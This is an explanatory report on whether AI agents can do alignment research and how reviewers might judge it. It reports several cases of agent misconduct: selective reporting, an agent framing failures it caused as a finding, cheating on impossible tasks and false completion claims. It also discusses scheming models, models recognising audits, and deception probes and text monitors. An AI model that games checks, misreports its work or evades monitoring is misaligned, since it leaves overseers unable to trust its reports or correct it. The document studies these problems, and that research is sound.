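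The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

The personality agent picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", without a clear reason. It trained a model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model trained on cheerful text will tend to use more cheerful words, so the result was close to trivial. The agent's paper cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original. David Africa, who co-wrote the original, said it "basically misses the point of our paper", which was to map out personality traits in a way that could guide future training.

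The alarm agent tried six statistics calculated from the model's internal workings. None did better than methods that ignore those workings, so the agent concluded in its paper that the statistics offer no advantage. It recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence instead, but Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that other researchers had already published this idea.

The agents were much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the personality agent unexpectedly found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

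Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when it tried the alarm question. Developers have released stronger models since.

### Is an early negative result a failure?

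In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results when experiments failed. A review of the logs and code found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Before the experiment, seven of the 11 collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick results.

The agents of Gunsilius and colleagues, by contrast, usually reported a significant effect in data that contained none. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a "compelling" finding, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to send drafts to critical reviewers. The main agent in each run was also told to double-check its helpers, and it caught five results that they had made up or misreported.

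Honest negative results can still be uninformative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some internal signal would make a good alarm. Suppose also that, if one exists, each statistic the agent tries has a 10% chance of capturing it, and a small experiment detects a working statistic half the time. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success, so six attempts would all fail 74% of the time even if a good signal existed. Six failures therefore lower the chance that one exists only from 50% to 42%. Nguyen made the same objection without the numbers, calling the agent's conclusion "a huge leap".

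Both agents could have done much more, as each left over half of its model budget unspent. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and the alarm agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the personality agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

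Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues didn't count it as such, because they define a hacked paper as one that deceives the reviewer with an unsupported claim. The comparison still has some merit, because an agent that must hand in a paper can always write one about what didn't work, and these agents had no option to report that they had failed to answer the question.

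The agents failed because they stopped before they had run an experiment that would probably have found the effect they were looking for.

Agents that report negative results probably didn't set out to find them. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (a claim that some effect doesn't exist) without prompting, although people do so more freely. A researcher who plans from the start to show that an effect is absent can design a large enough experiment, but an agent that arrives at the same claim by elimination may have only its small early trials to support it.

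### Work that an employer would accept

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but an employee would have had to revise or redo the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

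One task was a pilot experiment on other models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The figure was accurate and the agent hadn't cheated, but its own mistake had caused the failures. Someone who read only the summary could easily have found the result interesting.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard either. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is particularly serious for an agent that works alone, because it can't remove its weaker results if it thinks they are good.

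Scores are rising quickly, at least for some models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, though GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 65%.

In another Epoch test, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) examined whether agents could invent a new training technique. They compared the agents' inventions with a method from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. These agents had a measurable goal, but it didn't indicate where to look for a new idea. The test covers only one technique, which may have been unusually hard to find.

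### Good designs and weak questions

Newer models are much better at designing a study than at deciding what to study. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports a blind test in political economy by Free Systems, which used the published research of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, as the human standard. Judges preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred GPT-6.2 Astra's 93% of the time. On research questions, no OpenAI model won even half of the comparisons, and only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat the human standard.

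This comparison is demanding because Snyder, and presumably journal editors, had already judged his published questions worthwhile. It also covers only one scholar in one field. Still, it suggests that better experimental skills don't automatically bring better judgement about what to investigate.

An idea can also look better before it is carried out than after. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language processing, 19 written by people and 24 by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher received an idea at random, without knowing its source, and spent about 100 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Reviewers who also didn't know the source then rated the finished projects from 1 to 10.

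| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated clearly higher before anyone tried them, but not afterwards. The final differences between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more on all four measures. People working on AI ideas spent an average of 19 fewer hours, which could explain a little of the drop. But reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and thought both had followed the original ideas about equally closely.

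Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and a current one might do better, especially if poor experimental design was part of the problem. Even so, the study's expert reviewers overestimated the effectiveness of the AI ideas by almost two points, while they were nearly right about the human ones. This is a reason for caution about judges that read only a description of an idea, such as the one Tong and colleagues used to train their idea generator.

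### Systems that choose among their own results

A research system without an outside score still has to decide which of its experiments to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, made this choice. Each system ran or collected five experiments. The researchers ranked these by the trained models' performance on the training and validation data, then swapped the test scores so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test result.

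After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Both systems were selecting by test score, as in the best-of-ten problem, even though nobody had told them to maximise it.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems puzzles in which some labels were deliberately wrong. With 20% of the test labels wrong, even a perfect solver should score about 80%, and with 30% wrong, about 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In these runs it had used only part of the data it was given or created its own, and its papers did not always mention this. It had not trained on the test data.

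The systems also made arbitrary choices. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list about 80% of the time, however the list was ordered. A paper built on that choice could be completely accurate and still give readers no reason to care about those four datasets.

A reader can miss most of these problems. A language model given only the finished papers identified them with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. When it was also given the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the papers that didn't have the problem in question.

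These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3-mini. The Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better, and each provided a single script to reproduce its results. But Gunsilius and colleagues still found selective reporting in models from late 2026.

### Correct answers to unintended questions

Mathematics makes it easier to separate correctness from value, because experts can check a proof even if nobody needs the result. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, in December 2025 on 700 problems marked as open in an online database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

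| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct for the intended problem and apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 13 addressed the intended question and four seemed to be new. Two of the four solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues' experts thought that none of the four would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. One did lead to a paper, though, after mathematicians and AI extended the result.

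Most of the 50 unintended answers came from ambiguous terms. Aletheia had not received the database's definitions, so it often chose a valid interpretation that made the problem trivial. In other cases the wording was wrong. Erdős misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, the database copied his wording accurately, and Aletheia correctly solved the question as written, which was still non-trivial.

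Checking whether an answer was new took the most work. At one point nine solutions appeared to be new, but that number kept falling as people found earlier solutions, even after the paper was public. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seemed not to realise that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese competition.

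A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether that statement is what Erdős meant or whether someone has already published the result. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem worded so vaguely that nobody was sure whether an AI had solved the intended version. The problem now counts as fully solved by AI, with no earlier solution found.

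Feng and colleagues think that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An agent that tries 700 problems tends to solve the easiest ones first, and these are often ones that experts never bothered with. The low value of the answers therefore reflects the choice of problems as well as the agent's ability.

### What happens when people choose hard problems

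AI systems have also solved problems that mathematicians cared about a lot. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which experts had believed for 80 years and which set a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) explains that the model found its counterexamples with tools from algebraic number theory that had been developed for unrelated purposes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with proofs checked in Lean.

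Machine-made results don't have to be trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested models on 68 open Erdős problems that people had selected in advance for their interest and difficulty. The best model solved about 3% of them at $300 per attempt, or roughly $10,000 per solution. The older models in the test solved none. Each solution was worth having because of how people had chosen the problems.

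These successes are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could have chosen the problems itself. Erdős posed the question about unit distances, and generations of mathematicians decided that it mattered. *FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that it measures only problem-solving, and quotes the mathematician Litt, who finds discovering the right intermediate statements much harder in his own work than proving them.

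### More papers than people can sort

Agents can now produce sound but unoriginal work in large quantities. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded their own journal. People chose the research topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected one of their own claims before publishing it. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less novel than human research.

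On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Most of the papers probably came from people who used AI as a tool, though these figures don't show how many AI wrote. The cap applies regardless of quality, so a researcher with three important results in a month has to hold one back, while someone with two trivial ones can submit both.

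## Can reviewers tell sound alignment research from convincing research?

The expert reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers, but they had already spent months on the same questions. Reviewers of new research rarely have that advantage. In alignment, they may also have to decide, largely from the research itself, whether a company can safely release a powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that agents that never try to deceive anyone could still produce badly wrong research that passes review.

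### The argument

In one plan, each generation of agents helps people study the next. Each round ends with an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the company releases the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

This plan could fail because the first agent is scheming and sabotages the work. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align a later agent, though the company would then at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and consider a company that has failed but believes it has succeeded. Their argument has four premises:

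1. Researchers cannot directly measure the alignment of a very advanced AI, so they study proxies.
2. Someone has to judge what each proxy shows and then combine many uncertain results into one assessment. People make systematic mistakes at both tasks.
3. Agents that learn from human approval learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, but not the ones reviewers miss.
4. Most sciences correct their mistakes through later experiments, but in alignment the correction may come only after the release of a dangerous system.

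If all four hold, a large body of research could survive careful checking and still support a false conclusion.

Researchers already depend on proxies. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that the company's best overall measure of alignment is an automated audit of the kind Petri performs. Scores improved a great deal between May and November 2025, either because newer models behaved better or because they had become better at recognising audits. Leike's team examined the models' internals to estimate the effect of recognition, and their best guess is that it was minor. Another benchmark can't easily settle the question, because the models might recognise that one too.

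Most of the evidence that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements comes from other fields. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physics has been good at correcting its errors because its hypotheses are easy to test, while psychology has done worse. They give no error rate for alignment researchers. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that people in the field disagree about which work is good. So some of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show that they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

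Reviewers also can't isolate the difficult judgements and check only those. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous conversation and what to put in the summary. Any of these choices could change the conclusion, even though the task looks like routine engineering.

### What training on approval leaves behind

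Agents make mistakes and misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these cases, so we can infer little from the figures about how many errors reviewers miss.

Training could hide errors, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Training would then remove errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

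| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After training | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 |

The research has improved, but by much less than it seems. Reviewers find 82% fewer errors, while the number they miss falls by only 18%. If they judged the agent by the errors they found, they would trust it far too much. The example assumes that training never teaches the agent new subtle errors. If it did, the number missed could rise.

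Human researchers want approval too, and their errors also tend to be ones their colleagues overlook. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure to win approval is stronger on agents because training optimises them for it directly. They give four more reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch than people's.

Agents may make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers might not think to check for them. In one hypothetical example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The file name is easy to change if a reviewer notices it. Models can already recognise text written by other models from subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from its style.

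Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Nearly all of Chen and colleagues' agents took the same basic approach to sycophancy, which is some evidence that they think alike.

Agents also produce far more research than people do, so there are more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to work quickly. The problem would get worse if agents began designing the field's measures of success, because a flaw in one measure would affect every study that used it.

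An alignment solution for very advanced systems might depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow. This is a forecast, and the evidence so far is against it. Wen and colleagues could understand and check even the method they called "alien".

### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is right. Suppose researchers run five tests on a model, and each test has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. If the tests err independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all miss it for the same reason, for example because the model identifies all of them as tests, the chance stays at 20%.

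The table shows how much this matters for an assessment, assuming that 20% of such models have the fault and that the tests never raise a false alarm. In the middle row, all the tests miss the same 1% of faults because of a shared blind spot, and they otherwise err independently. Each test on its own still misses 20% of faults.

| How the tests err | All five miss the fault | Chance of a fault after five clean results |
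|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| With a 1% shared blind spot | 1.03% | 0.26% |
| Always together | 20% | 4.8% |

Even the small blind spot makes a hidden fault about 30 times as likely as it would be if the tests were independent. More tests would hardly help, since the chance that all of them miss the fault would still be 1% with 50 tests instead of five.

In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how training shapes a model's character. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may fail, so together they justify less confidence than they appear to. A reviewer who read the papers one at a time could approve them all without noticing the shared assumption.

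Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal the problem either. Suppose two tests each miss a fault half the time, independently, and a third misses it exactly when the other two agree (both catch it or both miss it). Any two of the tests are independent, but all three miss the fault 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and a new model that could would undermine them all at once.

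These are facts about probability, and they apply equally to human research. Nobody can tell from the calculation how large the shared blind spots in alignment research are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks of which evidence depends on which assumptions. These networks can include only the dependencies someone has thought of.

Another option is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but that requires trusting the agent that picks them. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that agents periodically run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to check. However, if the old research shared a mistake, the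 new studies could score well by reproducing it.

### Results that are unsafe to verify

Researchers in other fields also make shared mistakes, and they usually find out when something fails. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. The most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, but a patient may die if the drug fails. A petri dish experiment is safe but may not predict the drug's effect in a person.

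A developer who wants an AI to make money has many options between these extremes. The AI can start by trading with imaginary money, move on to real money, and finally try to raise the value of a company. Each step is closer to what the developer wants and carries more risk, but a reckless developer could survive several failures even at the last step. Work on making AI more capable has similar feedback, because good research ideas eventually raise benchmark scores, even though it may be hard to tell which ideas are good.

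The most direct test of whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is aligned would be to build it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it did, nobody could correct the method and try again. Griffin suspects that alignment may have no test that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct, and that automated alignment research could therefore fall behind capabilities research.

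The stakes make the final test unsafe, but the claim that safer tests will teach researchers too little is a forecast. Griffin says this forecast depends on how well findings about current models apply to much stronger ones and on whether progress is gradual. If each generation differs only slightly from the last, some errors should show up while they are still fairly harmless.

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, expects unsound alignment research to convince the people who review it. In what he considers the typical path to disaster, a company asks an early powerful AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", which looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The company's researchers find it convincing, and the company goes ahead.

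Wentworth doubts that the obvious precautions would help. The researchers could ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but arguments that sound good to a particular group of people are much easier to find than a real solution. They could also examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but that wouldn't show that its proposal would work.

Wentworth's account is a series of plausible steps, without data on how likely each is. Agents have since produced work that fits his description, such as the personality paper, but that paper's reviewer wasn't convinced. His scenario requires slop that also convinces the people who know the subject best.

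One participant in the online discussion *Anti-Slop Interventions?* questions how the company could get from an AI that produces slop to a superintelligence, since the AI's ideas for improving itself should be slop too. Griffin's trade-off suggests an answer. Bad ideas for making an AI more capable will fail on a benchmark, so the company can discard them and keep the good ones, but it may have no comparable test for ideas about aligning a superintelligence. The same AI could then be useful for capabilities research but misleading for alignment research.

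Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, lists five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task: how easy it is to verify, how clearly it is specified, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields it combines. At the least, hard-to-supervise tasks are difficult to verify and lack a clear specification, so agents may well produce large amounts of experimental work before they can reliably judge what it means.

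### Starting with what people can check

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a four-year plan. The plan, as summarised in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike has since moved to Anthropic, where he worked on the nine-agent study, and he still favours this approach.

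*Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers need to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do, and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Since alignment is their own field, they should be able to understand the work of a model at their level. If people could eventually have solved the problem, such a model could too.

Leike also thinks much of the work can be measured. Weak-to-strong training and automated audits both have scores. Where no score exists, researchers could write a marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, correct the loopholes and repeat until the scheme is hard to exploit. This is a reasonable way to find loopholes that people can recognise. But Wen and colleagues' agents found new hacks after each patch, and the writers of a marking scheme can't correct a mistake they share.

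Leike proposes compensating for agents' weak research taste. Developers could train models on examples of good taste, or let agents try many ideas and filter the results. They could also have agents repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would remove most lucky results, but it wouldn't expose a false assumption that every repetition shared.

He adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of researchers' time, so automating everything else would still speed up the field enormously. That seems right about speed but is a weaker argument about safety, because a decision that takes an hour can determine how to interpret a year of experiments.

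Leike acknowledges that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. In 2025 his team spent much of its oversight research trying to improve models on hard fuzzy tasks, but made little progress. The team doesn't know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has answers for don't benefit from careful reasoning, so its methods would have had nothing to improve.

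### Judging the process as well as the output

A reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking into who wrote it and how carefully other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused and the second process-focused, and notes that most judgements use both. For example, a manager who reviews an employee's code may be able to catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee hid on purpose. The review is still adequate if the manager has good reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any.

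This helps explain why people can trust colleagues' research without fully checking it. They know roughly how their colleagues work and what they are trying to do. They know much less about how an agent works, so they have to examine its output more thoroughly. Carlsmith suggests gathering similar evidence about agents by studying their behaviour in many situations and developing tools that reveal their reasoning and aims.

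An older proposal, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, uses "process" more narrowly than Carlsmith does. It recommends training AI systems on how they go about a task, so that they have less reason to game a measure of the outcome. Carlsmith uses it to mean everything that led to the output, including the agent's training and past record.

Evidence about the process helps most against deception, but Bowkis and colleagues assume the agent isn't deceptive. An honest agent can still hold the same mistaken theory as its reviewers. To address their argument, the evidence would have to show that the agent is usually right about similar questions, and for the hardest questions nobody has answers to check against.

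Carlsmith is more hopeful about experiments than about theory. He distinguishes three kinds of research: research that aims to improve a number, "normal science" such as biology and physics, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He classes most current alignment research, which consists of experiments on models, as normal science. People have a good record of judging such work, and alignment researchers can run experiments faster and examine their subjects more closely than biologists can.

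Conceptual research has a worse record, since philosophers and futurists still disagree about many of their basic questions. Carlsmith largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that any safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to turn varied experimental results into one estimate of risk. He is more optimistic than they are because he expects agents to do a vast amount of experimental work on how to evaluate research, and people could then use the results to judge conceptual work.

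### Are people any better?

Human researchers also share assumptions, overlook errors and want their papers accepted. As Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, a safety assessment written entirely by people could be wrong for the same reasons as one written by agents. They argue that agents' errors are likely to be harder to find than people's. They give reasons and examples, but they don't compare the error rates of people and agents on the same work.

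Carlsmith points out that people may be able to judge alignment research by other people, whose motives and methods they understand, without being able to judge an agent's. He finds this gap in the argument that if people could solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise a solution, and so should be able to recognise one from an agent.

The right comparison also depends on the alternatives. Carlsmith worries that if AI greatly speeds up capabilities research, people working without AI will be too slow to keep AI safe. A company might then have to choose between a flawed assessment written with agents' help and an even less complete one written by people alone. It could also delay the release, an option Carlsmith considers extremely important.

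### Learning from easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge the hardest work, developers could train agents on work that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. Carlsmith describes a way to test this. Researchers who can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3 could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on both levels could handle level 3.

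The test cannot distinguish a model that has learned to give correct answers from one that has learned to give answers that convince the marker. At levels 1 and 2, these answers are nearly the same, so both models would pass. At level 3 the answers would differ, but nobody could see the difference.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example closer to alignment. Developers want an agent that can design an experiment to show whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent may learn a lot about what makes models behave as they do, but if the tests don't really measure honesty, it will have learned to predict something other than honesty.

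It is unclear whether skills carry over far enough. According to Leike, the nine-agent study focused on weak-to-strong training in the hope that agents could move on to less clearly defined work. But the study's methods gave mixed results on new tasks.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

Another approach is to split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. In a "debate", two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each points out flaws in the other's case. The judge may then need to settle only the step on which they disagree. Carlsmith suspects that some gaps in expertise are too large for this to work. A giant team of ordinary crowd workers, for example, probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory even with the help of a debate. He expects the method to do better when the work is only at the level of the best human experts.

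Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using it for safety assessments. First, some parts still require expert judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about an ordinary one. Second, the answers to the parts have to be combined. This is simple for a deductive argument, where the conclusion holds if every step does, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. In the example of the five tests, people could correctly establish that each test misses 20% of faults, then wrongly multiply the figures to conclude that only 0.03% escape all five.

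Researchers can test these methods where someone already knows the answer. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent string theory results with an AI that hasn't seen those results. He also proposes planting errors in research and measuring how many of the errors reviewers find with and without AI help, as do Bowkis and colleagues. Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that access to the logs and code would make a large difference, although their reviewer was a language model.

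A test with planted errors would be more informative if the reviewers did badly. Reviewers who missed simple planted errors would almost certainly miss subtler natural ones. But reviewers who found every planted error might still miss mistakes the testers hadn't thought to plant, including any that follow from a belief the whole field shares.

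## How should a research goal for such agents be written?

A research specification is the written goal, rules of evidence and acceptance tests that someone gives a research agent. If the whole specification is "find interesting results about probes that detect deception in a model's activations", an agent could satisfy it without finding anything useful. Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them, for example to tell whether the model is lying.

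An agent could train a probe on true and false statements about where cities are, and report that the probe classifies new ones almost perfectly. That result would be trivial, because researchers have known for several years that models internally separate familiar truths from falsehoods, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

The agent could also claim that its probe "detects the intention to deceive". *Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI misbehaviour, found that published deception probes often flag harmless sarcasm and recitation. No result could disprove this claim, because the agent could say that the model secretly meant to deceive in those cases and did not mean to whenever the probe missed a lie.

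The agent could also build a test in which every lie follows an instruction to lie and every honest answer follows an instruction to be honest. A probe could then get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. Some published probes seem to have a similar weakness by accident. Von Klinski and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random lie a higher deception score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. One probe scored 0.90 when the lies and honest answers came with different role instructions, but 0.33 when they came with the same one.

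### A question someone needs answered

The first fix is to replace "interesting" with a decision that depends on the answer. Suppose a company uses a language model to read its coding agent's actions and flag suspicious ones, and wants to know whether a probe would catch more of the agent's false reports without raising more false alarms. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) gives two reasons a company might ask this. Text monitors are expensive to run, and the most powerful ones rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not stay readable or faithful.

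This clause follows Larson and Van Cleemput's advice to aim discovery programs at questions people already have. Some experimental evidence also supports being specific. Li and colleagues had an agent create a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. They wanted it to be difficult, so a lower score was better. The agent's own model scored 84.4 out of 100 when a person had supplied a one-sentence aim, and 43.5 when the agent had been given a detailed specification and a chosen set of sources. The sources may account for part of the difference, and the same model wrote the benchmark and checked its quality.

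The question also needs a definition of lying that doesn't depend on guessing intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For the company, a false report can be any statement that contradicts something the coding agent has seen, such as "all tests passed" after a log showed three failures. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training data mostly from such falsehoods because anyone can label them from the transcript. The definition leaves out true but misleading statements and lies about hidden goals, so the answer won't cover those.

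### Rival explanations

A probe that separates lies from honest answers may be responding to some difference between them other than honesty. The specification should name the likely alternative explanations and include cases where they predict different results.

Von Klinski and colleagues did this for disobedience. They told a model to answer in square brackets, asked for 7 + 6, and compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. A probe that tracks truth should flag "[11]", while one that tracks disobedience should flag "(13)". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly flagged the correct answer. The exception scored 0.96 on this test but ranked answers backwards on some others.

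The researchers then trained a probe on data that included wrong answers given on instruction. It scored 1.0 on the bracket test, as expected after that training. More impressively, it scored 0.98 when true and false answers shared the same role instruction.

Naming rival explanations can't rule out the ones nobody has thought of. On Gemma 4, for example, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for rival explanations but scored only 0.17 under the shared role instruction.

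### Known results and a rule for beating them

Next, the specification lists what people already know. For instance, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether monitors could spot an agent secretly working on a side task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. An agent that reported only that probes can compete with text monitors would be repeating their result.

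The company's question remains open, however. AUROC averages over all possible alarm thresholds, including many that would overwhelm the company with false alarms. The probes also relied on asking the agent about its behaviour after each step. The researchers used a more specific question on their second benchmark because long jobs otherwise produced false alarms, but the company might not know what to ask.

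The list should include simple methods as well as published ones. Here it has four:

- the company's text monitor
- the best published probe
- the model's own answer to "Did you respond truthfully?"
- a classifier that sees only the instructions, which would reveal whether they give the labels away

Such a list may improve the agent's ideas as well as filter them. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from their agents' work on sycophancy, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% with the survey, though this was a single run.

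A rule modelled on the Dalmatian test, under which Graffiti kept a bound only if it beat every earlier one for some stored graph, can then decide what counts as a finding. The version for probes has two parts:

1. In every case, the probe flags at most 2% of honest statements, including sarcasm and recitation.
2. In at least one case that people named in advance, it catches at least 5 percentage points more of the lies than every listed method.

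The table applies this rule to invented scores. Each percentage is the share of 200 lies that a method catches.

| Method | Short jobs | Long jobs | Jobs with a deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | 80% | 52% | 61% | Listed |
| Published probe | 72% | 58% | 66% | Listed |
| Model's own answer | 45% | 40% | 38% | Listed |
| Instructions only | 1% | 2% | 1% | Listed |
| Probe A | 79% | 57% | 65% | Rejected |
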